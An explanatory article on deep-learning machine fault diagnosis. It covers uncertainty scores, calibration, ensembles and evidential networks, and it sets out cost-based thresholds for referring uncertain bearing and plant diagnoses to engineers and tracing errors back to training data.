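# Referring uncertain machine-fault diagnoses to engineers and tracing errors to training data

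## Fault-diagnosis networks and the cases they cannot settle

Machine fault diagnosis identifies what is wrong with a machine from measurements taken while it runs, such as the vibration of a bearing or gearbox, the current a motor draws, or the temperatures and pressures in a chemical plant. Specialists used to design by hand the signal features that mark each fault. Deep neural networks, which learn these features from labelled recordings, now dominate the research. Baddou, Dadda and Rzine (2026), in *Towards a Resilience-Oriented Framework for Fault Diagnosis Under Varying Operating Conditions*, found 2,529 journal articles on data-driven bearing diagnosis from 2020 to 2026. About 43 percent of them used convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters along the signal.

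Fault-diagnosis networks do very well on laboratory data, but they can be wrong with high confidence, especially on faults absent from their training data. A wrong diagnosis may leave a damaged bearing in service or stop a healthy machine. One response is to refer uncertain cases to an engineer and later trace the errors to the training data that produced them.

### One bearing and four possible answers

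A ball bearing carries a rotating shaft on balls that roll between two rings, an inner race on the shaft and an outer race in the housing. When a pit forms on a race or a ball, metal strikes it repeatedly as the shaft turns, and the timing of the impacts depends on which part is damaged. An accelerometer, a sensor that measures vibration, picks up the impacts through the housing. Case Western Reserve University's *Apparatus & Procedures* describes a test rig in which magnetic bases hold the accelerometers to the housing of a two-horsepower motor and a recorder takes 12,000 samples a second.

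Software then cuts the recording into short windows, which the network classifies one at a time. In *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024) cut the Case Western recordings into windows of 512 samples, each starting 200 samples after the start of the previous one. Each window lasts about 43 milliseconds, or roughly one and a quarter turns of the shaft. At that spacing, a continuously running sensor produces sixty windows a second, so nobody can check them all by hand.

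For each window the network's last layer produces one raw number per class. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, write it in the usual form:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{o_j}}$$

Here $o_c$ is the raw output for class $c$, and $k$ is the number of health states in the training data. For example, with four classes (healthy, inner-race fault, outer-race fault, ball fault), the raw outputs for one window might be 1.0, 4.0, 2.0 and 0.5. The formula then gives probabilities of 0.041, 0.823, 0.111 and 0.025, and the system reports the most probable class, an inner-race fault, with a confidence of 0.82. The formula does not guarantee calibration, which would mean that answers given with a confidence of 0.82 are right 82 times in 100.

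Engineers can use the same four probabilities both for detection, which establishes that some fault exists, and for diagnosis in the strict sense, which identifies the fault. Zhou, Droguett and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction in *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications*. In the example, the probability of some fault is 0.959, well above the 0.823 for an inner-race fault. For another window, the probabilities might be 0.01 for healthy, 0.50 for inner race, 0.47 for outer race and 0.02 for ball. Detection is then nearly certain, but the diagnosis is close to a coin toss between inner and outer race. That result is enough for a planner who will replace the bearing either way, but not for an engineer who wants to know why it failed. Baddou and colleagues' system uses one stage to detect a fault and another to identify it.

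Many experiments in this field use data from two public datasets. Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center* holds recordings of healthy bearings and of bearings with a single fault, 0.007 to 0.040 inches across, cut into the inner race, the outer race or a ball. The Ottawa dataset, which Huang and Baddour (2019) published as *Bearing Vibration Data under Time-varying Rotational Speed Conditions*, contains 60 ten-second recordings made while the shaft speed changes. In each recording, the bearing is healthy, has a fault in one of the same three places, or has faults in all three.

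High accuracy on the Case Western data is weak evidence that a network will diagnose faults well in a factory. According to *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026), the dataset's four standard classes separate almost perfectly and may not reflect industrial conditions. With so few hard cases, the dataset is also poorly suited to testing how a system handles them.

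### The closed list of classes

Softmax divides a total probability of one among the listed classes, so it assigns no probability to "none of these". This relies on the premise that the classes in the training data are the only ones that exist, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

The calculation also discards the overall level of the raw outputs. Subtracting 10 from each raw output in the example above gives −9, −6, −8 and −9.5, but the probability of an inner-race fault is still 0.823 because the common factor cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. A window that matches every class badly can therefore receive the same confidence as a window that matches one class well, if the gaps between the raw outputs are the same.

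The network therefore always gives a new fault one of its existing labels. Jalayer and colleagues point out that this label may be for the wrong fault or may be "healthy", and that "healthy" is possibly even worse. If the label is for the wrong fault, someone will at least inspect the machine.

Zhou and colleagues showed both kinds of error on the Ottawa data. They trained an ordinary convolutional network on the healthy, inner-race, outer-race and combined-defect recordings, leaving out the ball defects. They divided the recordings into windows of 1,024 samples, about five milliseconds, and converted each window into a small image of its frequencies over time. The network classified a window from a bearing with a ball defect as "healthy" with high confidence, and an image of random numbers as "combined defects" with a probability of 1.00. These single examples don't show how often such errors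 occur, but they do show that confidence need not fall on unfamiliar input.

A longer list of classes would help only to a limited extent. Historical data usually miss some faults, especially the rare ones, as Li and colleagues note, and a reliable machine supplies few failures to learn from. The list also depends partly on how researchers choose to divide the faults. Jalayer and colleagues split the outer-race faults in the Case Western data by their position relative to the bearing's load, which gave them six classes where others use four. Neither version has a class for damage to the cage, the frame that keeps the balls apart. Cage faults do appear in a different Ottawa collection, the constant-speed *University of Ottawa Rolling-element Dataset* (2023).

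### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar cases

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the data, and more examples of the same kind do not remove it. For instance, electrical noise in an accelerometer's circuit can hide the faint impacts of a small pit, so that windows from healthy and damaged bearings look alike. More recordings from the same sensor would have the same noise. Valdenegro-Toro compares this to measuring a table with a ruler, where repeating the measurement does not make any reading more precise.

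Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and suitable new data can reduce it. Suppose a network has trained on thousands of inner-race windows but only a few dozen ball-fault windows. Its representation of ball faults will be imprecise, and more recordings of them will improve it. Distinguishing this uncertainty from noise helps determine whether to collect new recordings or reduce the noise with a better sensor.

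The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Valdenegro-Toro counts incorrect labels as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, because collecting more data with the same labelling errors does not correct them. But an engineer who finds a mislabelled recording can fix its label, so some aleatoric uncertainty can be reduced.

An out-of-distribution case is one unlike the training data, such as a new fault, a familiar fault at an unfamiliar speed, or readings from a failed sensor. Baddou and colleagues explain that a network that has learned a fault's signature at 900 revolutions per minute may miss the same fault at 1,500. Zhou and colleagues simulated accelerometers that add a constant offset, drift steadily, exaggerate the signal or lose precision, and their ordinary network gave overconfident predictions on the corrupted signals.

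Epistemic uncertainty should be high in all such cases, but uncertainty scores do not always reflect this. When Baddou and colleagues tested a system under operating conditions absent from its training, changes that altered the signal's frequencies led to low-confidence predictions, which the system flagged, but changes that altered its amplitude led to confident errors.

### Deferral, coverage and risk

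Deferral means passing a case to a human instead of acting on the model's diagnosis. The usual rule compares an uncertainty score $u$, which should be higher when the diagnosis is more likely to be wrong, with a threshold $t$. The system accepts the diagnosis when $u \le t$ and defers the case otherwise. A simple score is one minus the largest class probability. The inner-race window above has a score of 0.177, so the system would accept its diagnosis at a threshold of 0.2 and send the case to an engineer at a threshold of 0.1.

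A designer could instead add "I don't know" as a class and train the model to select it. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose decision model, distinguishes this from deferral because the extra answer depends on the training examples, whereas an operator can choose any deferral threshold after the model is trained.

Two quantities describe what a deferral rule achieves. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides without an engineer. Risk on accepted cases is the model's error rate on those cases alone. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, give the general definitions; for $N$ test cases with true classes $y_i$ and diagnoses $\hat{y}_i$ they come down to

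$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[u_i \le t]$$

$$\text{risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[u_i \le t]\;\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \ne y_i]}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[u_i \le t]}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one if the statement in the brackets is true and zero otherwise.

Suppose a monitoring system diagnoses 1,000 windows of gearbox data and gets 60 of them wrong. It defers the 100 with the highest uncertainty scores, which include 33 of the errors. Coverage is 90 percent, and the risk on accepted cases is 27 out of 900, or 3 percent, compared with 6 percent with no deferral. If the system had picked 100 cases at random, they would have included about six errors and the risk would have stayed near 6 percent, so the gain comes entirely from how well the score ranks the cases.

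Neither quantity means much without the other, because a very low threshold can bring the risk close to zero by sending almost everything to the engineer. Both also depend on the test cases. If these include no new faults, the reported risk does not cover new faults. Some errors would get past any threshold on this score. The random-number image that received a probability of 1.00, for example, has a score of about zero, so the system would accept it.

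### The working loop

A complete system runs through six steps, and the last leads back to the first.

1. Score: the software computes an uncertainty score for each window alongside the diagnosis.
2. Threshold: it compares the score with a limit that the operators set beforehand, and either accepts the diagnosis or defers the case.
3. Review: an engineer examines the deferred case and decides what is wrong with the machine, or orders an inspection to find out.
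4. Trace: if the diagnosis was wrong or the case abnormal, the team works back to the cause. This is traceability analysis. It may turn up a mislabelled recording, a fault missing from the training data, or a loose sensor.
5. Correct: the team repairs the labels or records the missing fault, and retrains the model.
6. Retest: the new model faces data that played no part in its training. Its scores will have changed too, so the old threshold needs checking before the model returns to service.

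The second step does not catch confident errors. Only an inspection or a breakdown reveals them, and they then enter the loop at the fourth step without having been deferred. A plant that traces only its deferred cases will miss them.

The first half of the loop is much older than deep learning. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea of a classifier that may decline to answer back to C. K. Chow's work in 1957. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived an optimum rule for when to decline and described how errors fall as rejections rise. That rule deals with cases that fall between known classes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this ambiguity rejection and distinguishes it from novelty rejection, which covers cases too far from the training data, including the output of broken sensors.

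Machine diagnosis needed to reject both ambiguous cases and cases unlike any known class, and researchers had combined the two tests by the 1990s. In *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999) had training data from only two converters, one fresh and one worn to the legal emission limit, because ageing more of them on an engine bench cost too much. Following Chow's rule, their system named a converter's condition only when the probability exceeded 0.7. The rule cannot detect an unknown class, so they added a separate test that rejected any measurement far from both examples. Their method did not cover what happened to rejected cases afterwards, although they noted that rejected measurements might be grouped into new classes for the system to learn. Ren and colleagues' *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning*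 (2024) linked rejection to this later step by coupling manual intervention to traceability analysis.

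## Computing how uncertain a diagnosis is

Most methods for computing an uncertainty score first produce class probabilities and then reduce them to one number. Gillis and Trappenberg point out in their survey of these methods, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), that the two steps are largely independent. The methods differ in how much computing they need and which wrong diagnoses they give a low uncertainty score.

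### Scores from one run of the network

One minus the largest softmax probability costs nothing extra, because the network computes the probabilities anyway. This score depends only on the winning class. Predictive entropy uses all the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{k} p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln k$, when all $k$ classes are equally likely. With four classes the maximum is 1.386. The earlier inner-race window, with its confidence of 0.82, has an entropy of 0.628. The window that was split almost evenly between inner and outer race has an entropy of 0.826.

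Both scores detect uncertainty between known faults, but they are close to zero whenever one class takes nearly all the probability, so they miss confident errors such as the one on the random-number image.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

Even when the probabilities point to the right fault, they may be too high or too low. To measure calibration, a tester groups windows by confidence and compares the mean confidence in each group with the share of correct diagnoses. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of windows in each group:

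$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of windows in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share diagnosed correctly and $\text{conf}_b$ the mean confidence. An invented test of 1,000 windows shows the calculation:

| Confidence | Windows | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
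| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| All | 1,000 | | 0.80 | | 0.060 |

The result depends partly on where the tester draws the group boundaries. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores. This network is right on 800 of the 1,000 windows, so if it gave every window a confidence of 0.80, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help in choosing which windows to defer.

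Temperature scaling is the usual cheap correction. It divides every raw output by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{o_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{o_j/T}}$$

Engineers choose $T$ on labelled data kept out of training, and applying it at run time takes one division per class. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence. With $T = 2$, the inner-race window's probabilities become 0.126, 0.567, 0.208 and 0.098. The diagnosis is still an inner-race fault. Dividing all the raw outputs by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest, so temperature scaling never changes a diagnosis or the accuracy.

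It can greatly improve calibration. *Co-ViTDefect* (2026), a paper on recognising defects in images of concrete, reports that it cut the ECE of a group of networks from 0.214 to 0.042 on held-out images.

Calibration has a narrower benefit for deferral. It gives a threshold a plain meaning, so an operator can defer every diagnosis with more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. But if the engineer only has time for 100 windows, the system defers the 100 with the highest uncertainty scores. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), Rabanser and Papernot show that any correction that only stretches or squeezes the confidence scale leaves the order of cases unchanged, so the system defers the same windows as before. They use the term "ranking error" for the accuracy a system loses because its score accepts the wrong set of cases. In the earlier gearbox example,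 the 100 deferred windows contained 33 of the 60 errors. A perfect order would have included all 60, but this kind of rescaling would not add any of the missing 27.

Temperature scaling is a slight exception, because it acts on the raw outputs and not on the final confidence. Suppose window A has raw outputs of 0, 10, 8.5 and 0, and window B has 0, 3, 0 and 0. At $T = 1$ their confidences are 0.818 and 0.870, so A goes to the engineer first. At $T = 2$ they are 0.673 and 0.599, so B goes first. This reordering cannot happen with only two classes. According to Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), temperature scaling rarely reorders cases in practice, and a better order requires methods that add information, such as several networks or a score that uses the network's internal features.

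Calibration also holds only for data like those used to choose $T$. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a calibrated model can still assign high confidence to wrong diagnoses when conditions change.

### Several predictions for one window

The methods that need more computation make several predictions for the same window and compare them. If the predictions differ, the training data do not determine the diagnosis.

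Dropout sampling gets these predictions from a single trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's internal units at each step, so that no unit becomes too dependent on the others. Dropout sampling, often called Monte Carlo dropout, keeps the random switching on after training. The software runs each window through the network many times, averages the probabilities and measures their spread. Training takes no more computation than usual, but every pass adds a full run of the network. At 50 passes per window, a sensor that produces 60 windows a second needs 3,000 runs a second.

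All these passes are variations on one trained network, so they can give similar outputs for a window that none of them handles well. Gillis and Trappenberg report that dropout sampling tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, and that the result depends on the fraction of units the designer switches off. In a study by Shun Wang and colleagues of bearings recorded over their whole working lives, the prediction ranges from dropout sampling contained the true value only 48 percent of the time. A separate correction on held-out data widened the ranges and raised the figure to 94 percent.

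A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution over possible values. In principle, its prediction is an average over every possible set of weights:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\; p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Here $x$ is the window, $y$ the fault, $w$ a set of weights and $D$ the training data. The term $p(w \mid D)$ gives more influence to weights that fit the data well. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so the software draws a limited number of weight sets from an approximation of $p(w \mid D)$ and averages their predictions. A common approximation stores a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of values to learn, and each draw requires another run of the network.

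The approximation is also the weak point of Bayesian networks. Very different sets of weights may fit the training data equally well, but the common approximations concentrate around one set and miss how its predictions differ from those of the others. Bayesian networks have consistently done worse than ensembles in the benchmarks that Gillis and Trappenberg review.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Fault Diagnosis Under Calibration* (2024), Lin and Li use a Bayesian network to address both uncertainty and calibration. Besides aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, their method estimates distributional uncertainty, which comes from a shift between the training data and the data in use. They also add a calibration loss, a quantity that an optimiser reduces by adjusting the model, so it can in principle change more than the single number that temperature scaling sets. They applied the method to two bearing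 datasets.

An ensemble consists of several networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. The system averages their probabilities. Training time, storage and computation all grow in proportion to the number of networks. Five is a common number, and adding more brings little improvement. For the sensor above, five networks require 300 runs a second, a tenth of what 50 dropout passes require, so the extra resources an ensemble needs can be mainly for training and storage.

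The networks in an ensemble start from different weights and reach different solutions, so their disagreement is more informative than the spread of predictions from a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles as the accepted standard for estimating uncertainty, although their advantage shrinks once designers calibrate the individual networks. Jalayer and colleagues compared dropout sampling, Bayesian networks and ensembles on rotating machinery.

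Ensembles still miss errors that all their members share. If a technician labels a batch of outer-race recordings as inner-race faults, every network learns the same mistake, and they all agree on the wrong answer. Detecting the mistake requires evidence from outside the networks, such as a comparison of the impact frequency in a recording with the frequency expected for each fault.

### Splitting the entropy

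Several predictions also make it possible to divide the total uncertainty into two parts. Let $p_m$ be the probabilities from network $m$ in an ensemble of $M$, and $\bar{p}$ their average. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues give the standard split in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026):

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

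The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which measures how uncertain each network's prediction is on its own. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information between the choice of network and the predicted class. It measures how much the prediction depends on which network made it. The same formulas work for dropout passes and for draws from a Bayesian neural network.

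Suppose two ensembles each classify a fault as inner-race or outer-race. In the first, every member assigns each fault type a probability of 50%. In the second, half the members assign 100% to inner-race and the other half assign 100% to outer-race.

| | Every member 50/50 | Half 100/0, half 0/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.693 | 0 |
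| Mutual information | 0 | 0.693 |

The value 0.693 is $\ln 2$, the highest possible entropy for two classes. Any score that uses only the average prediction is the same for both ensembles, and both windows should go to an engineer. The mutual information can then help in choosing a remedy to try, either a better sensor where the networks agree that the signal is ambiguous or more recordings where they contradict each other.

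### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to get a similar distinction from a single run. For each class, its last layer gives an amount of evidence $v_c$, which is zero or more, instead of a probability. Zhou, Chen and colleagues apply the idea to bearings in *Reliable and Intelligent Fault Diagnosis with Evidential VGG Neural Networks*. Their formulas, for $k$ classes, are

$$V = \sum_{c=1}^{k} (v_c + 1), \qquad p_c = \frac{v_c + 1}{V}, \qquad w = \frac{k}{V}$$

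where $w$ is the uncertainty. The values $v_c + 1$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. More evidence makes it narrower.

With four classes and no evidence, each class has a probability of 0.25 and $w$ is 1. With 36 units of evidence for an inner-race fault and none for the other classes, that fault has a probability of 0.925 and $w$ falls to 0.1. If the same 36 units are split equally between inner-race and outer-race faults, each has a probability of 0.475, but $w$ is still 0.1. The uncertainty $w$ depends on the total amount of evidence, so it doesn't show whether the evidence conflicts. A deferral rule based on $w$ should therefore also check the largest probability.

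Zhou, Chen and colleagues trained such a network on clean Case Western recordings with ten classes: healthy bearings and three kinds of fault, each in three sizes. They then added noise to the test windows of one class at a time. The average uncertainty was 4.3 percent on clean data. For the corrupted classes it rose with the noise, as a useful score should, to 34.9, 52.5 and 66.4 percent.

The accuracy figures in the same experiment can be misleading because only a tenth of the test windows were noisy. A network that missed all of them could still score about 90 percent, and the average under strong noise was 92.3 percent. With medium noise on one of the ball faults, accuracy was 95.1 percent, but the network recognised only 51.3 percent of the noisy windows.

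The uncertainty didn't always rise when the network failed. In the mildest simulated sensor failure, the accuracy for the smallest ball fault was 89.9 percent, or about 304 errors in 3,000 windows. Only 300 of those windows carried the fault, and the network made few errors on clean windows, so it must have misdiagnosed nearly all 300. The average uncertainty was only 23 percent for this class but 56 percent for the largest outer-race fault, which the network mostly diagnosed correctly. A threshold between these would tend to defer the wrong class. Gillis and Trappenberg list overconfidence far from the training data as a known weakness of basic evidential networks.

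### Recent diagnostic systems

Hayat, Ahmad and colleagues combine dropout sampling with temperature scaling in *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework* (2026). They tested it on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 recorded variables and 20 faults. Their network gives less weight to sensors that were unstable or uninformative in the training data. It diagnosed 93.6 percent of the test windows correctly. Its ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.040 for the same network without the sensor information. Both versions used the same temperature, so this small difference comes from the sensor information, not the scaling.

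Calibration was much worse on the cases that most need review. On the hardest 11 percent of the windows, the ECE was 0.292, about eight times the overall figure. The version without sensor information scored 0.327 there, but the team had selected these windows because that version's predictions for them were wrong or uncertain, so the comparison favours the new network. For one fault, a change in the temperature of a feed, the ECE was 0.380, and only 40 percent of the windows given this label had the fault. For 18 of the 20 classes in the results, the ECE was 0.016 or less. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that a single calibration temperature cannot correct errors specific to one class.

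The test was also easier than real use. Hayat and colleagues cut the data into overlapping windows and shuffled them before separating training from test data. Zhou, Chen and colleagues did the same, and their neighbouring windows shared 684 of 784 samples. Both test sets therefore contain near-copies of training windows. This overlap, called data leakage, makes test results look better than results in the field.

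In *An Uncertainty-Aware Bayesian Deep Learning Method* (2026), Wang and Wang used field data to diagnose compensation capacitors, which maintain the signal in the track circuits railways use to detect trains. An inspection vehicle recorded 8,782 track sections on five lines, and maintenance reports supplied the true condition of each capacitor. Their system combines dropout sampling with weights drawn from a distribution fitted to the last phase of training. It identified 97.8 percent of the conditions correctly, compared with 94.6 percent for a similar network without sampling.

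The system rejects about 6 to 8 percent of cases. For the capacitor's condition, it uses the simplest score, the largest class probability in the averaged predictions. Neither the accuracy nor the rejection rate gives the risk on accepted cases, which would show how many errors the rejections removed. Wang and Wang also pooled the data from all five lines before splitting it at random, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform on a sixth line.

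Another design makes a separate decision with the epistemic part. In *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025), Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues train ensembles on healthy operation only. Each network predicts what a sensor should read, as a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. The variance of the combined prediction splits in the same way as the entropy:

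$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the predicted means. If the epistemic part exceeds a limit, the system declares the case out of range and draws no conclusion from that sensor. Otherwise it raises an alarm when the reading differs from the prediction by more than $2.576\,\sigma_*$. That threshold adapts to the noise and should give 1 percent false alarms if the prediction errors follow a normal distribution. Each alarm rules out the faults that could not have caused it, so a false alarm can eliminate the true fault from the list of candidates.

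Mohammadi and colleagues tested the method on three systems: a simulated pair of water tanks, a truck's system for dosing urea into its exhaust, and a petrol engine's air intake. They also replaced the ensemble's out-of-range check with a one-class support vector machine (SVM), an older method that draws a boundary around the training inputs. The table's last column measures how often the alarms wrongly ruled out a candidate, weighted by how often the system detected the fault.

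| System | Rule | False alarms on healthy data (%) | Missed faults (%) | Wrongly excluded candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | Fixed threshold | 4.3 | 14.2 | 4.23 |
| | Adaptive threshold | 1.2 | 15.1 | 3.50 |
| | Adaptive, ensemble check | 1.2 | 16.8 | 1.13 |
| | Adaptive, SVM check | 1.2 | 17.7 | 0.94 |
| Truck exhaust | Fixed threshold | 15.0 | 36.5 | 6.23 |
| | Adaptive threshold | 3.8 | 47.9 | 3.27 |
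| | Adaptive, ensemble check | 3.7 | 50.9 | 2.90 |
| | Adaptive, SVM check | 3.8 | 49.7 | 2.51 |
| Engine | Fixed threshold | 2.5 | 34.6 | 2.93 |
| | Adaptive threshold | 0.5 | 35.9 | 0.80 |
| | Adaptive, ensemble check | 0.5 | 38.4 | 0.66 |
| | Adaptive, SVM check | 0.5 | 41.7 | 0.95 |

The adaptive threshold accounted for nearly all the reduction in false alarms on healthy data. The epistemic check mainly reduced errors in the list of candidate faults, with a large effect on the simulated tanks and a small one on the two real systems. It also increased the number of missed faults in every case. Because the networks were trained only on healthy data, a real fault can look like data outside the training range, and the check then discards the evidence. If an engineer is available, referring such cases to them would be safer than drawing no conclusion.

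The SVM had the better result in the last column for two of the three systems. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that an ensemble's disagreement reflects only the inputs that mattered during training, so an input that had little influence then can change a lot without making the networks disagree. The SVM takes every input into account, but it becomes less reliable as the number of inputs grows.

### Whether the two parts can be separated

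Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, although the names suggest that each part measures one cause. Their reason is that the same variation can fall on either side, depending on the model and its inputs. For example, a network that receives only vibration data treats changes in shaft speed as noise, but it could learn to account for them if it also received data from a speed sensor.

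Experiments with images give a further reason for caution. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh found that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are so strongly correlated that they measure nearly the same thing. *Position* (2025), which questions the use of these categories for language models, explains that in practice aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar images about as well as epistemic ones do, and epistemic estimates predict disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones do.

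Christensen and colleagues trace part of the problem to the arithmetic. They show that in an ensemble of $N$ networks, the aleatoric and epistemic parts cannot vary independently when the aleatoric part is at or below $\ln 2 / N$, which is 0.139 for five networks. Suppose four of five networks give an inner-race fault a probability of 100 percent, and the fifth gives it 90 percent and an outer-race fault 10 percent. The total entropy is 0.098, of which the formula assigns 0.065 to the aleatoric part and 0.033 to the epistemic part, although the outputs of four networks indicate no ambiguity in the signal.

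Larger networks make this more common because they tend to give more confident predictions. When Christensen and colleagues increased the size of their image networks from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20 percent. The aleatoric part often detected image classes absent from training better than the epistemic part did. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the epistemic share but, as usual, required more computation.

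None of these experiments used machine data, but the calculations apply to any ensemble of classifiers. Total entropy is a sensible default for deciding whether to defer, since either kind of uncertainty is a reason to involve an engineer. Splitting it into the two kinds is more useful afterwards, as a hint about where to look. High mutual information is a reason to check whether the training data cover the case, but low mutual information is not evidence that they do.

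## Setting the threshold for manual review

An uncertainty score ranks cases, and the threshold determines how many of them go to an engineer. A plant can calculate the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews, or choose a target error rate and find the threshold that meets it on labelled data.

### Weighing an error against a review

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs a plant 5,000 on average and a review costs 200 of an engineer's time. The engineer gets 2 percent of reviewed cases wrong. If $q$ is the probability that the model's diagnosis is wrong, accepting it costs $5{,}000\,q$ on average. A review costs 200 plus a 2 percent chance of losing 5,000, or 300 in total. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

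$$5{,}000\,q > 200 + 0.02 \times 5{,}000, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > \frac{200}{5{,}000} + 0.02 = 0.06$$

In general, the system should defer when $q$ exceeds the engineer's error rate plus the ratio of review cost to error cost. The inner-race window from the earlier example has a 17.7 percent chance of error if the model's confidence is accurate. Accepting the diagnosis would cost 885 on average, so the window should go to the engineer.

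If the engineer never makes mistakes, the threshold for review follows Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states this rule for any number of classes. The model declines to answer when its largest class probability is at most $1 - c$, where $c$ is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. $c$ can vary from case to case. Inspecting a pump next to the control room costs less than sending someone up a wind turbine, so a pump diagnosis can be sent for review at a lower level of uncertainty.

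Hendrickx and colleagues note that the rule requires a review to cost more than a correct diagnosis and less than an error. Even within that range, a review can cost too much to ever be worthwhile. With four classes, the most probable class has a probability of at least 0.25, so $q$ never exceeds 0.75. In the example, a review that cost more than 3,650 would therefore never be worthwhile.

The threshold depends on the engineer's error rate as much as on the fee. If the engineer gets 10 percent of the deferred cases wrong, the threshold rises from 6 to 14 percent. Deferred cases are harder than average, so an error rate measured on routine work may be too low for them.

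### When a missed fault costs more than a false alarm

Missed faults and false alarms rarely cost the same. Suppose a missed fault costs 50,000 and a false alarm costs 2,000, while a review still costs 200 and the engineer still errs 2 percent of the time on healthy and faulty machines alike. Suppose also that the model is 97 percent confident that a machine is healthy.

- Accepting "healthy" costs 0.03 × 50,000 = 1,500 on average.
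- A review costs 200 + 0.02 × (0.03 × 50,000 + 0.97 × 2,000) = 268.80, or about 269.

The case should be deferred, although its 3 percent chance of error is only half the earlier threshold. If the model were 97 percent confident of a fault, accepting the diagnosis would cost 0.03 × 2,000 = 60, while a review would cost about 1,171, mostly because of the small chance that the engineer clears a damaged machine. That diagnosis should be accepted, so the right decision depends on the diagnosis as well as the model's confidence.

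Repeating the calculation for every probability of a fault gives two thresholds. The system should accept "healthy" below 0.49 percent and "faulty" above 59.5 percent, and refer everything in between to the engineer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses such double thresholds for a fixed number of reviews. It shows that, when all errors count equally, the most useful cases to review are those closest to a probability of 50 percent. With the costs above, the most useful case has a fault probability of only 3.8 percent. Reviewing it saves about 1,646 on average, compared with 280 for a case at 50 percent.

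That 3.8 percent is also the point at which a plant with no engineer available should switch its diagnosis from "healthy" to "faulty". *From Data to Decision* (2025), a paper on failures in optical networks, calculates this threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed fault, which here is 2,000 / 52,000.

A designer can also test thresholds on data to find the one with the lowest total cost. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) assigns costs of 25,000 dollars to a missed failure, 500 to a false alarm and 5,000 to a correct alarm. For its cost-aware models, it tests thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 and uses the one with the lowest total cost on the training set. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, these costs imply a threshold of 500 / 20,500, or 2.4 percent, because a correct alarm saves 20,000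 dollars rather than the full 25,000. Choosing the threshold on the training set is risky because a flexible model makes fewer errors on cases it has already fitted than on new ones.

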